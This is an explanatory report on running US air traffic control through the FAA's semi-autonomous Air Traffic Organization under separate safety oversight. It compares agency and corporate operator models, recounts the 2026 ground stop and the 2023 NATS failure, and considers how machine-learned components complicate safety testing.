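# Running Safety-Critical AI Through a Semi-Autonomous Government Agency with Separate Oversight

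## What it means to run a safety-critical system through a semi-autonomous agency

A semi-autonomous agency is a public body inside or under a government department that has its own chief executive and delegated powers but still answers to a minister or agency head. Governments mostly use such agencies for high-volume services such as issuing passports and paying benefits. Some also use them to run systems whose failure can kill people. The main example here is air traffic control in the United States. The Air Traffic Organization (ATO), part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs the system under a chief operating officer. Another part of the FAA, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV), oversees the ATO's safety.

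This arrangement developed around equipment whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance. Software that learns its behaviour from data fits some parts of the arrangement well and others poorly. Identifying which parts requires knowing who is responsible for what.

### Who does what

The operator runs the system day to day and carries primary responsibility for its safety. In US air traffic control, the operator is the ATO. The FAA's governing internal directive, *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), explicitly gives the ATO primary responsibility for safe air navigation services. The overseer, the AOV, sets safety requirements for the operator, checks compliance and can require changes. It does not direct traffic or buy radars, and its approval of a change does not relieve the ATO of responsibility for the result.

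An accident investigator works out why something went wrong and recommends how to prevent a repeat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is outside the FAA, does this for US aviation. An auditor checks whether a public programme is well run and delivers what it promised. US air traffic control has two auditors, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

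Suppose two aircraft pass too close to each other because a controller's display showed one of them in the wrong place. The ATO repairs the display and records the event. The AOV checks whether the ATO followed its own safety procedures when it installed the display, and can order a correction. The NTSB may investigate the causes. A year later, the inspector general may ask why the replacement displays are late and over budget.

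Investigators and auditors can only make recommendations, but their findings reach the overseer in two ways. The ATO must send the AOV its proposed reply to any safety recommendation from the NTSB, an inspector general or the GAO, and seek the AOV's "concurrence", which the FAA defines as a search for consensus, not formal approval. The AOV can also treat an outside finding, or a whistleblower's report, as evidence that the ATO has broken a requirement. The ATO may then have to correct a problem when it could otherwise have replied to the recommendation without acting on it.

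### From Next Steps to the performance-based organization

The agency form came from a British effort to manage the civil service better and had little to do with safety. In *Civil Service Management*, her statement to the House of Commons in February 1988, Thatcher accepted her efficiency unit's report, *Improving Management in Government: The Next Steps*. The report's main recommendation was to move the executive work of government, as distinct from policy advice, into "agencies" within departments. A chief executive would run each agency day to day, within a framework of objectives and resources that the responsible minister set in consultation with the Treasury. Staff would generally remain civil servants.

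Alan Beith, a Member of Parliament, feared that ministers would keep exercising power without answering to the House for it. Another member, Robert Sheldon, pointed out that policy often changes because of what people learn while carrying it out, and asked how agencies and departments would keep sharing that experience. Thatcher replied that ministers would still answer to Parliament for everything their departments did, including the work of the agencies.

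The programme grew quickly from its first agency, the Department of Transport's Vehicle Inspectorate, in August 1988. Peter Kemp, the Treasury official in charge, told Parliament that he aimed to move 75 percent of civil servants into agencies. The government passed that mark by 1997, with more than 100 agencies, according to *Next Steps in retrospect* (Chisholm, 2017).

How well it worked is harder to judge. Mihm (1997), a GAO official, told Congress in his testimony *Performance-Based Organizations* that the agencies met 79 percent of their key targets in 1995–96, though 14 agencies missed at least half of theirs. The Passport Agency cut the unit cost of its services by 4.3, 5.2 and 7.25 percent over three years. These are the agencies' own figures, and a British evaluation found that targets were often set only slightly above the previous year's results. The figures also mostly measure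 cost and speed, so they give some reason to believe that autonomy improves management but almost none to believe that it makes a dangerous system safer.

Mihm also found that Beith and Sheldon had been at least partly right. An agency told to reduce its deficit may propose charging users a fee, which is both a management decision and a policy decision about who should pay for a public service. When results were poor, nobody could easily tell whether the minister's policy or the chief executive's execution was at fault. About 40 percent of agencies had a senior official, the "Fraser Figure", to coordinate with the department, but evaluators found that this person could rarely represent both sides in a balanced way. In air traffic control, a management decision can also be a safety decision, for example if an operator told to reduce delays proposed spacing arriving aircraft more closely.

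Vice President Al Gore brought the form to the United States as part of his programme for "reinventing government". Gore (1996), in *Governing in a Balanced Budget World*, proposed performance-based organizations (PBOs), whose chief executives would sign contracts, gain freedom from many personnel and budget rules, and lose their jobs if they did not deliver results. The National Partnership for Reinventing Government's *Performance Based Organizations* (1999) describes PBOs as committing to specific, measurable goals in exchange for flexibility over personnel, procurement and other services.

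Gore thought the semi-autonomous form suited work such as processing patents, paying benefits and selling groceries to the military. He argued that it did not suit making policy or enforcing regulations, because only governments do that work and business standards cannot measure it.

Few agencies became performance-based organizations (PBOs). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Federal Student Aid as a Performance-Based Organization* (2025) lists seven original candidates, including the military's grocery stores, federal mortgage insurance and the operation of the St. Lawrence Seaway. None of the seven formally became a PBO, although Congress gave the patent office many of the features. The student aid office became the first PBO in 1998. The only other body that a statute explicitly sets up as a PBO is the ATO, which runs air traffic control and was not on Gore's list. Mishandled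 air traffic can end in a collision, a more serious failure than keeping inventors waiting for patents, so the ATO needed something that the PBO model did not supply.

### The founding of the ATO and the AOV

The immediate reason for creating the ATO was that the FAA's modernization programme was in trouble. The FAA had begun replacing its air traffic equipment in 1981 under a proposed ten-year plan. Costs grew and schedules slipped, and in 1995 the GAO put the programme on its list of high-risk government activities.

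*Executive Order 13180* (Federal Register, 2000), which President Clinton signed on 7 December 2000, instructs the Secretary of Transportation to "move to establish" within the FAA a performance-based organization called the Air Traffic Organization (ATO). The order aims to increase efficiency, make better use of new technology, speed up modernization and respond better to travellers' needs, "while enhancing the safety, security, and efficiency" of air transport. A chief operating officer heads the ATO, reports to the FAA Administrator and signs an annual performance agreement. The Administrator may delegate any operational activity to the ATO but keeps general responsibility for safety, security and policy.

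Only one line in the order's list of the ATO's duties covers safety oversight. It requires the ATO to follow safety performance standards that the FAA develops and to respond rapidly to the FAA's safety and security oversight findings. The order does not name an office to make those findings. It does name a subcommittee of an aviation advisory committee to oversee the administration and management of the air traffic control system. *President Clinton Announces Actions to Improve Air Travel for American Consumers* (2000), a White House fact sheet from the same day as the order, says the new body will "focus solely on efficient operation" of air traffic control. Riechmann (2000), in *Clinton shifts FAA air traffic control to independent unit*, reported for the Associated Press that it would work separately from the FAA's regulatory and enforcement arms.

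In June 2002, President George W. Bush's *Executive Order Amendment to Executive Order 13180, Air Traffic Performance-Based Organization* (2002) removed a phrase describing air traffic services as "an inherently governmental function", a label for work that federal officials may not contract out. It did not change the ATO's planned place inside the FAA.

The ATO started three years after the order. Russell Chew, a former American Airlines captain and executive, became its first chief operating officer in June 2003, according to Aviation Today's *Q&A* (2004). Sources give two founding dates, and both are defensible. A briefing by the FAA (2004) puts the "rollout" of the ATO in November 2003 and the first realignment of its units in early February 2004. The FAA's later history uses the November date. The GAO uses February 2004, and the Reason Foundation's *Air Traffic Control Reform Newsletter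 #19* gives 8 February. The ATO combined the FAA's air traffic services, its research and acquisitions staff and Free Flight, a modernization programme. AVweb's *FAA's Extreme Makeover* lists five service units at the ATO's top level and five staff groups, one of them for safety.

The ATO had its own safety staff from the beginning, but the Administrator decided that this was not enough. According to the history that the FAA attaches to its oversight directive, the ATO's mission emphasized capacity and efficiency, so safety needed a commensurate emphasis from elsewhere. The Administrator therefore created the AOV and made it responsible for independent safety oversight of the ATO. According to the history, this happened after the ATO's start and before March 2005; it is usually dated to 2004.

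On 14 March 2005 the FAA issued the first version of the directive and accepted the existing airspace system as the baseline for oversight. The baseline covered the written safety standards, the airspace under the ATO's control, the navigation and traffic control systems already in use, and the existing arrangements for training and certifying staff. From then on, every change had to go through the ATO's safety management system. The FAA states that accepting the baseline did not imply that the existing system was safe or unsafe, and did not rule out high risks already in it.

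This was a practical choice, since nobody could have re-examined the whole airspace system while it was handling traffic. It also meant that the AOV would mostly scrutinize changes. Anything new had to pass scrutiny, but existing equipment could stay in use until someone altered it or detected a high-risk hazard in it.

### Autonomy and separation

The US design combines two ideas that are easily confused. Autonomy is supposed to improve management, and therefore the service, by giving a competent executive clear goals and room to act. Separation is meant to stop the operator from judging its own safety. Either can exist without the other. Britain created more than 100 agencies to divide policy from delivery, and some of them were regulators. The NTSB asked in June 2000 for an oversight function inside the FAA that would be independent of the air traffic service, half a year before Clinton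 ordered the creation of the ATO.

The case for separating oversight from operations holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Most safety margins in air traffic control reduce capacity. More space between arrivals means fewer landings an hour, and controllers cannot use a radar while it is down for checks. A manager who has to deliver capacity sees the lost capacity every day but does not see the accidents that the margins prevent. If the same manager also decides whether the margins are still necessary, they will tend to shrink. Autonomy makes the problem worse because it gives the manager more freedom and ties pay to results.

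The international rule comes from Doc 9734, the safety oversight guidance of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. In a passage that the FAA reproduces in its directive, Doc 9734 calls for "a clear separation of functions and responsibilities" between the regulator and the service provider, even when the provider is part of the civil aviation authority. The two should not overlap in structure or function, or report to the same higher management. ICAO allows an exception if a state can show that a merely functional separation has robust checks and balances and rules out any conflict of interest, even when the regulator takes enforcement action.

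The United States needs that exception. The FAA's organization directive (2024) gives the Administrator the functions of both delivering air navigation services and enforcing safety regulations on them through the AOV. The two bodies belong to different branches of the FAA, but both ultimately report to the Administrator. "No possibility" of conflict is a very demanding test for this arrangement, and whether the FAA meets it depends on the AOV's actual powers and reporting line.

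### The safety management system

Both bodies work through the ATO's safety management system (SMS) rather than watching every controller or testing every cable. An SMS is an organization's documented way of doing the four things the FAA requires: setting safety policy, assessing risks, checking results and training staff. In 2001, ICAO required states to have formal safety management procedures for air traffic services by November 2003, the month of the ATO's rollout.

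Safety policy defines who is responsible and what resources they have. The ATO must document its safety objectives, indicators and targets in coordination with the AOV. It must also keep a safety service that is organizationally independent of the units that deliver air traffic services, which repeats the separation between operator and overseer on a smaller scale within the ATO.

Before making a change, staff carry out safety risk management. They describe the new system or procedure, identify the hazards, estimate how severe and likely the harm from each would be, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. If they cannot reduce a high risk to medium or low, the change may not enter the airspace system. Skipping the analysis is sometimes legitimate, but the FAA treats that choice as a safety decision, which the ATO must justify in writing. When people in the field must act too quickly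 for a formal analysis, the analysis follows as soon as feasible. Each analysis must also include a monitoring plan that uses measurements from the real operating environment to check whether performance matches the prediction.

Safety assurance means checking the system while it is in service. The ATO collects data on incidents, equipment outages, missed maintenance and corrupt data, compares them with past baselines, and audits its own units. It uses these checks to find unforeseen hazards and controls that do not work, and feeds the findings back into risk management. Safety promotion includes training employees, testing their proficiency, sharing results with them and with the AOV, and building a culture in which they answer for the aspects of safety they control.

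The technical side of this arrangement depends mostly on the link between risk management and assurance. Risk management involves predicting how a system will behave, and assurance involves checking that prediction against what happens. How accurate the prediction can be depends greatly on the kind of system.

### Specified and learned systems

In a specified system, engineers write down the required behaviour in advance so that they can check the built system against it. A simple conflict alert, for example, projects the paths of two aircraft from their present position, speed and direction, and sounds an alarm if the projected distance between them falls below a set minimum within a set number of seconds. A tester can feed in two tracks, work out by hand whether the alarm should sound, and compare. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, and no written specification fully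 describes it. To build a program that recognizes pilots' spoken replies to a controller's instructions, developers give it many hours of recorded speech with correct transcripts, and training adjusts millions of numerical settings until the program's output mostly matches the transcripts. Nobody writes a rule for how a tired pilot on a bad radio pronounces "two seven left". Testers can count the program's errors on recordings not used in training, but the result holds only while the speech in service resembles the speech in the test. When the inputs or surroundings change, performance can drift even if nobody changes the software.

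A hypothetical airport tower illustrates the difference. Its controllers have a conflict alert of the specified kind. The alert follows its rule correctly but still produces many false alarms, because the rule cannot account for everything a controller knows, such as that both pilots have each other in sight or that a helicopter is about to turn away as it does every morning. After enough false alarms, controllers stop paying attention to the alerts. The ATO therefore considers a learned filter to help them notice the real ones. Its developers train it on several years of recorded alerts that reviewers have marked as real or false. The filter scores each new alert by how likely the conflict is to be real and hides those that score below a chosen threshold.

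The filter can let a false alert through, which leaves the controller no worse off than before, or it can hide a real one, which is a new hazard. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases the risk of hiding a real conflict.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the tower gets 1,000 alerts a month, of which 10 are real, and controllers overlook 5 percent of the real ones. They then miss 6 of 120 real conflicts a year. If the filter hides 90 percent of the false alerts and mistakenly hides 1 percent of the real ones, controllers see about 109 alerts a month, and one in 11 is real instead of one in 100. If the quieter screen makes them more attentive, so that they overlook only 1 percent of the real alerts they see, missed conflicts fall to about 2.4 a year, half of them hidden by the filter. If they still overlook 5 percent, missed conflicts rise to about 7. The filter reduces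 missed conflicts only if controllers overlook less than about 4 percent of the real alerts they see.

The same filter, with the same measured accuracy, can therefore make the tower safer or more dangerous, and testing the software alone cannot show which. The ATO's managers would see the drop in false alerts within a week, and controllers would probably thank them for it. But nobody would notice the hidden real alerts, about one a year in this example, unless somebody went back through the recordings to look for them.

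## Choosing where the operator sits in government

The operator has to pay for reviewing those recordings, hire people who know what to look for, and keep them on in years when money is short. How easily it can do this depends partly on where it sits in government.

The ATO is a unit of the agency that also regulates it. A government can instead keep the work in an ordinary division of a department, as Canada did until 1996. It can also set up a corporation and keep all the shares (Airservices Australia), sell some of the shares and let the company work under a licence (NATS in Britain), or hand the system to a non-profit company with no shareholders (Nav Canada). By March 2005, 38 countries had turned air traffic control into a self-financing business of some kind, which the industry calls commercialization. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2005) examined five of the resulting operators: the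 three named above and the state-owned corporations of Germany and New Zealand. Most details in the table come from that study and describe the situation in 2005.

| Form | Funding | Borrowing | Hiring | Control by elected officials | Distance from the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department's own division (Canada before 1996) | Annual appropriations | None of its own | Government staff, exposed to pay freezes | Direct, through the minister and the budget | Same department |
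| Semi-autonomous unit (the ATO) | Annual appropriations | None of its own | Federal employees | Through the budget and the FAA Administrator | Another branch of the same agency |
| Government-owned corporation (Airservices Australia) | User fees | Capital markets | Its own decision | The state owns it, and a competition regulator can reject fee increases | Separate authority |
| Part-private company (NATS) | User fees under a five-year price cap | Banks and investors | Its own decision | A 49 percent shareholding and some board seats | Separate authority, which also caps its prices |
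| Non-profit company (Nav Canada) | User fees | Public debt markets | Its own decision | Three of 15 directors, and a minister's power to order service for safety reasons | Separate department |

Funding is the biggest difference in the table between the ATO and the corporate operators. The ATO depends on annual appropriations from Congress and cannot borrow against future revenue to buy a radar that will last for decades. The corporations charge airlines fees based mostly on weight and distance, keep the proceeds, and borrow when they need more. In 2005, Nav Canada could borrow about $2.4 billion and had drawn $1.8 billion of it.

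Elected officials keep more control than the word "privatization" suggests. Australia's competition regulator turned down one of two fee increases that Airservices proposed after the 2001 aviation slump. Canada's transport minister can order Nav Canada to maintain or raise a level of service for safety reasons. But elected officials do lose some control, which is often what reformers want. Germany's operator moved 17 approach control units from airports into four centres, and its managers told GAO that they could now make decisions that would have been politically difficult under government control.

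An operator's separation from its regulator does not depend on who owns it. New Zealand's operator is wholly state-owned, but an independent authority regulates it. Congress could separate the ATO from its regulator without selling anything, which people often overlook when they argue about "privatizing" the system.

### What the comparisons of operators found

GAO staff visited the five countries, interviewed managers, unions, airlines and officials, and collected the operators' own figures. They concluded that safety had stayed the same or improved. In Germany, incidents in which aircraft came too close fell from 23 in 1995 to 8 in 2003. At NATS, the riskiest incidents fell from 9 in 2001 to 1 in 2004. At Nav Canada, losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the required distance, fell from 0.96 per 100,000 movements in 1999/2000 to 0.79 in 2003/2004.

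None of these three series starts before commercialization, which came in 1993 in Germany, 1996 in Canada and 2001 in Britain. They show improvement under the new operators, but not whether the old ones were improving just as fast. GAO acknowledged that the predecessor bodies had often not collected comparable data, that the operators defined their measures differently, and that it had picked the five as illustrations, so the results do not generalize. Still, the figures show no sign that the new operators let safety slip to save money in these five countries over these years.

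Later figures have the same limits. Nav Canada reported 0.7 losses of separation per 100,000 instrument flights in its 2025 fiscal year, within its own safety benchmark, according to the AVweb commentary *ATC Privatization, Again?* (Ryan, 2026). But surveillance technology, training and procedures have improved under both government and commercial management, and Ryan finds little direct evidence that privatization itself makes flying safer.

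The savings look larger, although these numbers also come from the operators. Nav Canada cut 1,100 mostly administrative jobs, 17 percent of its workforce, and calculated that airlines paid 20 percent less in fees than they had in ticket taxes. New Zealand's operator reduced its charges for en route flights by more than 30 percent. NATS cut its average delay from 2.7 minutes per flight in 2002 to 0.74 minutes in 2003. Private pilots did less well, because many had paid only fuel tax before and now owed fees. These fees were small, and Nav Canada charged private pilots a flat $58 a year.

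An operator that lives on fees is also vulnerable when traffic falls, as NATS found within months of its sale. About 95 percent of its costs were fixed. North American flights made up 14 percent of its traffic but 44 percent of its revenue, and after the attacks of September 2001 its revenue fell by 15 percent. By early 2002 it was close to insolvency and needed new money from both its private shareholders and the government. Nav Canada had saved $66.3 million for bad years. It used up the reserve, ran a cumulative deficit of $96.9 million, and raised its fees while the airlines were in the same slump.

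Commercialization also weakened Canada's regulator, Transport Canada. Many safety staff left for Nav Canada, and for the first six months the regulator had too few people to carry out inspections on time. British regulators told GAO that they needed people with controllers' expertise but struggled to recruit them because the operators paid controllers so well. Separating the operator from the regulator may therefore weaken oversight for a while, unless the government also raises pay at the regulator.

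The US controllers' union raised a different objection, arguing that controllers in Cleveland alone handled more operations a year than Canada's entire system, according to AIN's *GAO, NATCA Spar over Privatized ATC* (2006). Whether this is true depends on how one counts an operation (GAO put Canada's traffic at about 6 million movements in 2003), but the US system is certainly much larger, and none of the five countries tested the corporate form at that size.

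### Whether agencies perform better in general

Research on semi-autonomous agencies in general gives little support for the ATO's form. Overman and van Thiel (2016), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, tested the claim that moving public work into such agencies improves performance. They compared the whole public sectors of 20 countries on a range of indicators and found a negative effect on both output and efficiency. *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* finds a mildly favourable result using finer data from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016. It uses quasi-experimental methods, which try to isolate a reform's effect without random assignment. Value for money improved by 2.8 percent on average, or 1.7 billion euros over the decade, but the effects varied by country and by outcome.

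Both results could be right. An agency may buy things more cheaply while the government around it spends more on coordination. Governments with struggling public sectors may also create more agencies, which would make agencies look worse than they are in a comparison of countries. Neither study is about accidents, and an average over tax offices, museums and road authorities is weak evidence about one air traffic operator.

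Agencies may also appeal to ministers because they can deflect blame from the government. Overman (2017), in *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?*, combined the European Social Survey with an expert survey on tax and police services in 15 countries. Where an agency collected taxes, dissatisfied users blamed the agency and were less dissatisfied with the government. He found no support for the idea that agencies please citizens by being more responsive or more credible.

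The air traffic studies also cannot separate the effects of individual reforms. Commercialization brought user fees, borrowing, new management and, in most cases, more separation between regulator and operator at about the same time, while technology was improving everywhere. A government that wants only one of these reforms cannot tell from the studies how much of the benefit it would get.

### The dispute in the United States

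Proposals to take air traffic control out of the FAA are older than the ATO. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that campaigns for separation, has promoted them for decades, and its transportation director, Robert Poole, published his first in 1982. In 1994 the Department of Transportation proposed a non-profit government corporation funded by user fees and regulated by the FAA. Airlines did not back it, private and business aviation groups opposed it, and Congress held only one committee hearing. In 2000 Clinton ordered the creation of the ATO, which kept the operator inside the FAA.

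The proposal got furthest under Bill Shuster, who chaired the House transportation committee. His 2016 bill would have moved the system to a non-profit corporation modelled on Nav Canada. The committee approved it by 32 votes to 26 and passed a revised version by 32 to 25 in June 2017. Neither version reached a vote of the full House, and Shuster gave up in 2018. Every major airline except Delta backed the plan, and so did the controllers' union, despite its earlier doubts about the Canadian comparison. Business and private aviation groups opposed it again, as did members of the appropriations committees, who would have lost control of the budget.

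The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* argues for separating air traffic control from its safety regulator because the FAA regulates its own controllers less strictly than the airlines. After a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA began rewriting the rules on pilots' fatigue. Investigators had also named controllers' fatigue as a factor in a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, but according to the foundation the FAA made no comparable effort to revise controllers' schedules. The foundation also quotes the aviation scholars Clinton Oster and John Strong, who argue that trade-offs between safety and capacity would be just as hard after a separation, but that two organizations would have to argue about them in public. By the foundation's count, about 100 countries now get air traffic control from self-funded providers at arm's length from the regulator.

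An advocate chose these cases, and two crashes cannot establish a pattern. Oster and Strong's point is harder to answer, but it supports separating the operator from its overseer. It does not show that the operator should be a company or be funded by fees. The strongest objections are to the fees.

Private pilots in the United States can ask a controller for help, or land at an airport with a tower, without being billed. Ryan says these pilots fear that a self-funded operator would charge them more and cut service at small airports. They have some reason to, because Australia's operator, Airservices, decided to match its charges more closely to the cost of each location, which meant five years of increases at regional airports. Ryan also points out that fee-funded operators abroad have needed government help or sharp fee increases in downturns. He concedes that the midair collision near Washington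 in January 2025, which killed 67 people, exposed serious failures of oversight at the FAA, but he sees little evidence that private management alone would have prevented them.

Self-interest also plays a part. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found that private and chartered jets use about 16 percent of the FAA's services but contribute 0.6 percent of its operating budget, according to Truthout's *FAA Ground Stop Was a Failure That Was Decades in the Making*. Business jet owners would probably pay much more under almost any system that charged users what it costs to serve them.

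### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The dispute revived on 13 November 2026, when the FAA halted departures nationwide from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time (The Vanguard USA, *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers*). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News (*Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026).

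Bryan Bedford, the FAA Administrator, explained the cause to a House subcommittee on 1 December. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* summarizes his account. A contractor, L3Harris, was installing a router at a remote communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, to let old parts of the FAA's network exchange data with new digital equipment. Technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. One of them returned on 13 November, when the main fibre-optic line had a defect that nobody had noticed. The technician went ahead despite trouble with the configuration, and too much traffic went through a backup copper line. Older equipment began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

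The failure disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres. Some radio and radar feeds kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days. According to Boston 25 News, the FAA said the cause was not SMART, an AI planning tool it had extended to all the centres three days earlier.

L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of how the FAA supervised it.

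Advocates called for a new operator before the results were in. Poole (2026), in *Ground stop shows why air traffic control should be run as a public utility*, made the case three days after the failure, and National Review's *Time to Privatize Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommended the Canadian model the next day. When the administration asked Congress for $50.1 billion for aviation, the Cato Institute's *Trump Wants $50 Billion for Aviation, Congress Should Privatize Air Traffic Control Instead* replied that the FAA had still not spent $11.5 billion of the $12.5 billion Congress gave it for modernization in 2025. Agencies commit money well before they pay it out, so the FAA may have had plans for much of this. On the other side, Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, told Truthout that the FAA had long been "grossly underfunded" and that the annual budget process leaves an agency short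 of money. A coalition of more than 60 aviation groups asked for at least $30 billion and an end to government shutdowns, according to Anews' *Aviation coalition presses Congress for $30B* (2026).

Frankel and the Cato Institute both think that a system with a planning horizon of decades should not depend on a yearly vote. Cato would replace the vote with user fees, while Frankel's complaint points towards steadier public funding. The router failure does not settle which is better, because a company can also hire a contractor who installs a router badly. A different form of organization might have replaced the copper lines years earlier, so that nobody had to connect new routers to them in 2026, but that claim is about modernization and needs different evidence.

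### Testing the claim on the modernization programme

Two months before the ground stop, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reported on the FAA's plan for a "Brand New Air Traffic Control System". The FAA intends to finish the first phase, which covers communications, surveillance, weather and training equipment, by December 2028. It plans to replace voice radio systems nine years earlier than it first intended. By May 2026 it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre.

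GAO found no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. Officials supplied a rough figure for each part of the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind it. They acknowledged that the figures left out the government's own costs, most of the operating costs and the whole second phase. The FAA says it will need another $10.2 billion for that phase, excluding buildings. The FAA also had 11,389 separate project schedules but no master schedule. Different projects planned installations at the same sites, generally without coordinating them to limit disruption for controllers. GAO recommended a proper cost estimate and an integrated schedule, but the Department of Transportation agreed only in part.

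The FAA's modernization record weakens the case for the present arrangement. President Clinton ordered the creation of the Air Traffic Organization (ATO) partly to speed up modernization, but modernization is still a weakness after two decades under a chief operating officer. In 2024 GAO found that the council reviewing the FAA's modernization investments did not consistently monitor high risks. GAO had already found that the FAA had not updated the lifetime cost estimate for NextGen, its previous modernization programme, since 2017.

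Whether the form of organization is to blame is less clear. Federal ownership doesn't stop a manager from writing a cost estimate or combining schedules. A corporation would have an extra reason to do both, because lenders want to see such figures. GAO noted in 2005 that commercial operators need extensive performance data to raise private money. Annual budgets also make long schedules harder to keep. These differences make the reformers' claim plausible, but a corporate operator can also fall far behind. NATS planned to replace its old flight data systems in the 2000s, then by 2015, and now expects to do it in 2030.

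### The NATS failure of August 2023

One of those old systems failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS's safety and prices, appointed an independent panel to find out why. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs the event almost second by second.

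An airline files a flight plan that lists waypoints, which are coded positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, adds more waypoints and forwards the plan to NATS, whose software extracts the British part of the route for controllers. That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which put the aircraft's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

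The primary system treated this impossible result as a sign of corrupt data and shut down, as its designers intended, to protect the controllers from bad information. The backup ran identical software on the same plan, so it shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. NATS staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800, and NATS restricted traffic to match. No safety incident resulted, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

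Recovery was slow because the people who understood the system were elsewhere. The engineer who could restart it was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The restart did not help because another system kept sending the same flight plan. NATS waited more than four hours before calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

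The panel traced the cause to logic the programmers had missed, although NATS had told the manufacturer in its design document that the software must handle duplicate waypoints. Further tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version had the same gap, but also had a separate check that would have set the nonsensical plan aside for a person to handle and carried on with the rest. That check was lost when Frequentis rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, and NATS had never known it existed.

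On paper, Britain had the structure that American reformers ask for, a self-funded company with a regulator outside it. The regulator had two engineering inspectors dedicated to NATS's systems, down from three before 2018, with some help from colleagues who covered airports. It audited 38 of the 101 changes that NATS notified in 2023. It had audited none of the changes to this software, because it judged that a failure would not endanger aircraft. That judgement turned out to be correct, but nobody was checking as carefully whether a failure would strand passengers. NATS also had only a weak financial incentive to prevent delays. The most it could lose for them was 1.25 percent of the costs on which the regulator based NATS's prices. The panel noted that companies that own the cables to offshore wind farms can lose up to half a year's revenue over an outage.

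### What a learned system adds to the choice

If NATS had used a learned system to read flight plans, it might have handled the unusual plan correctly, or it might have guessed wrong and carried on without shutting down. In the second case, investigators would have had no missing rule to find. They could have rerun the plan, tried variations on it and searched the training data for similar routes, but the usual repair would have been to retrain the system, which can change how it handles other plans. Like the 2021 rewrite, retraining done for one purpose can remove a safeguard that people did not know they had. The operator therefore needs staff who can test for such losses, a vendor that cooperates, and money to repeat the tests after every change.

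Corporate operators have an advantage in hiring because they can match private salaries for people who know how to evaluate machine learning, which a department on government pay scales may not be able to do. But the overseer needs these people too, and Canada's experience suggests they will go to the operator if only the operator can pay that much. Two inspectors could not examine every change to specified software at NATS, and they would be even less able to keep up with a system that needs a fresh set of tests for every new version.

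No form of ownership removes dependence on a vendor. NATS considered that checking the manufacturer's code was not its job. The panel thought that reasonable, but wanted NATS to satisfy itself that suppliers tested enough. After the ground stop, Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, and the company answered that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since the day after the failure. With a learned system, the operator would also need the training data, the earlier versions and advance notice of any retraining. It has to secure these in the contract before it depends on the product, and a government department can do that as well as a company can.

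The choice of form matters most for funding, because retesting never ends. Under annual appropriations, a shutdown or a late budget can interrupt the tests while the system keeps handling traffic. Fees avoid that problem, but they fall when traffic falls. In a slump, airlines drop routes, change aircraft and fly at different hours, which can cause drift, so the need for retesting would rise just as the revenue to pay for it shrank. After NATS nearly became insolvent, it got a rule that automatically raises its prices when traffic drops below a set level. A fee-funded operator could reserve part of such an increase for testing. An operator inside a department could get similar protection if the legislature appropriated several years of testing money at once, much as Congress did for equipment in 2025.

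## Deciding what the operator may approve on its own

The delegation of authority is a written grant of power that sets out what a body may decide itself and what needs someone else's consent. It determines who decides, once the test results are in, whether a new version may go into service, regardless of who paid for the tests.

In a notice on the ATO's structure, the FAA (2010) stated that the Secretary of Transportation and the FAA Administrator had delegated to the ATO the authority it needed for its mission. The FAA's oversight directive lists the decisions in which the AOV has a say, and the ATO can make any other decision on its own. The directive's lists have no entry for trained software or for retraining it, so such changes need the AOV's consent only if they fall under another entry.

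The current directive replaced a 2020 version in April 2024 and appears to be still in force. The FAA listed it as active in January 2026, and the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), the ATO's working guide to risk, still linked to it in July. The ATO had until April 2026 to finish adapting its safety management system to the new version.

### Approval, acceptance and concurrence

The FAA sorts the decisions the AOV has a role in into three classes. The last row of the table gives examples of decisions left to the ATO.

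| Class | When the AOV comes in | What falls in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the ATO acts | Controls on high-risk hazards; changes to separation standards and waivers from them; the programme that defines how reliably equipment must be available; changes to the ATO's safety management system |
| Acceptance | Up to 30 days after the ATO acts | Changes to staff certification requirements, to the credentialing procedure for aeronautical information staff, and to flight inspection rules; new safety measures that reach outside the ATO; corrective action plans that the AOV has demanded |
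| Concurrence | While the ATO's text is still a proposal | Replies to safety recommendations from the NTSB, inspectors general and the GAO; notices telling ICAO where US practice differs from its standards |
| The ATO's own decision | No consent needed | Accepting medium and low risks; revising procedures within existing standards; deciding that a change needs no risk assessment |

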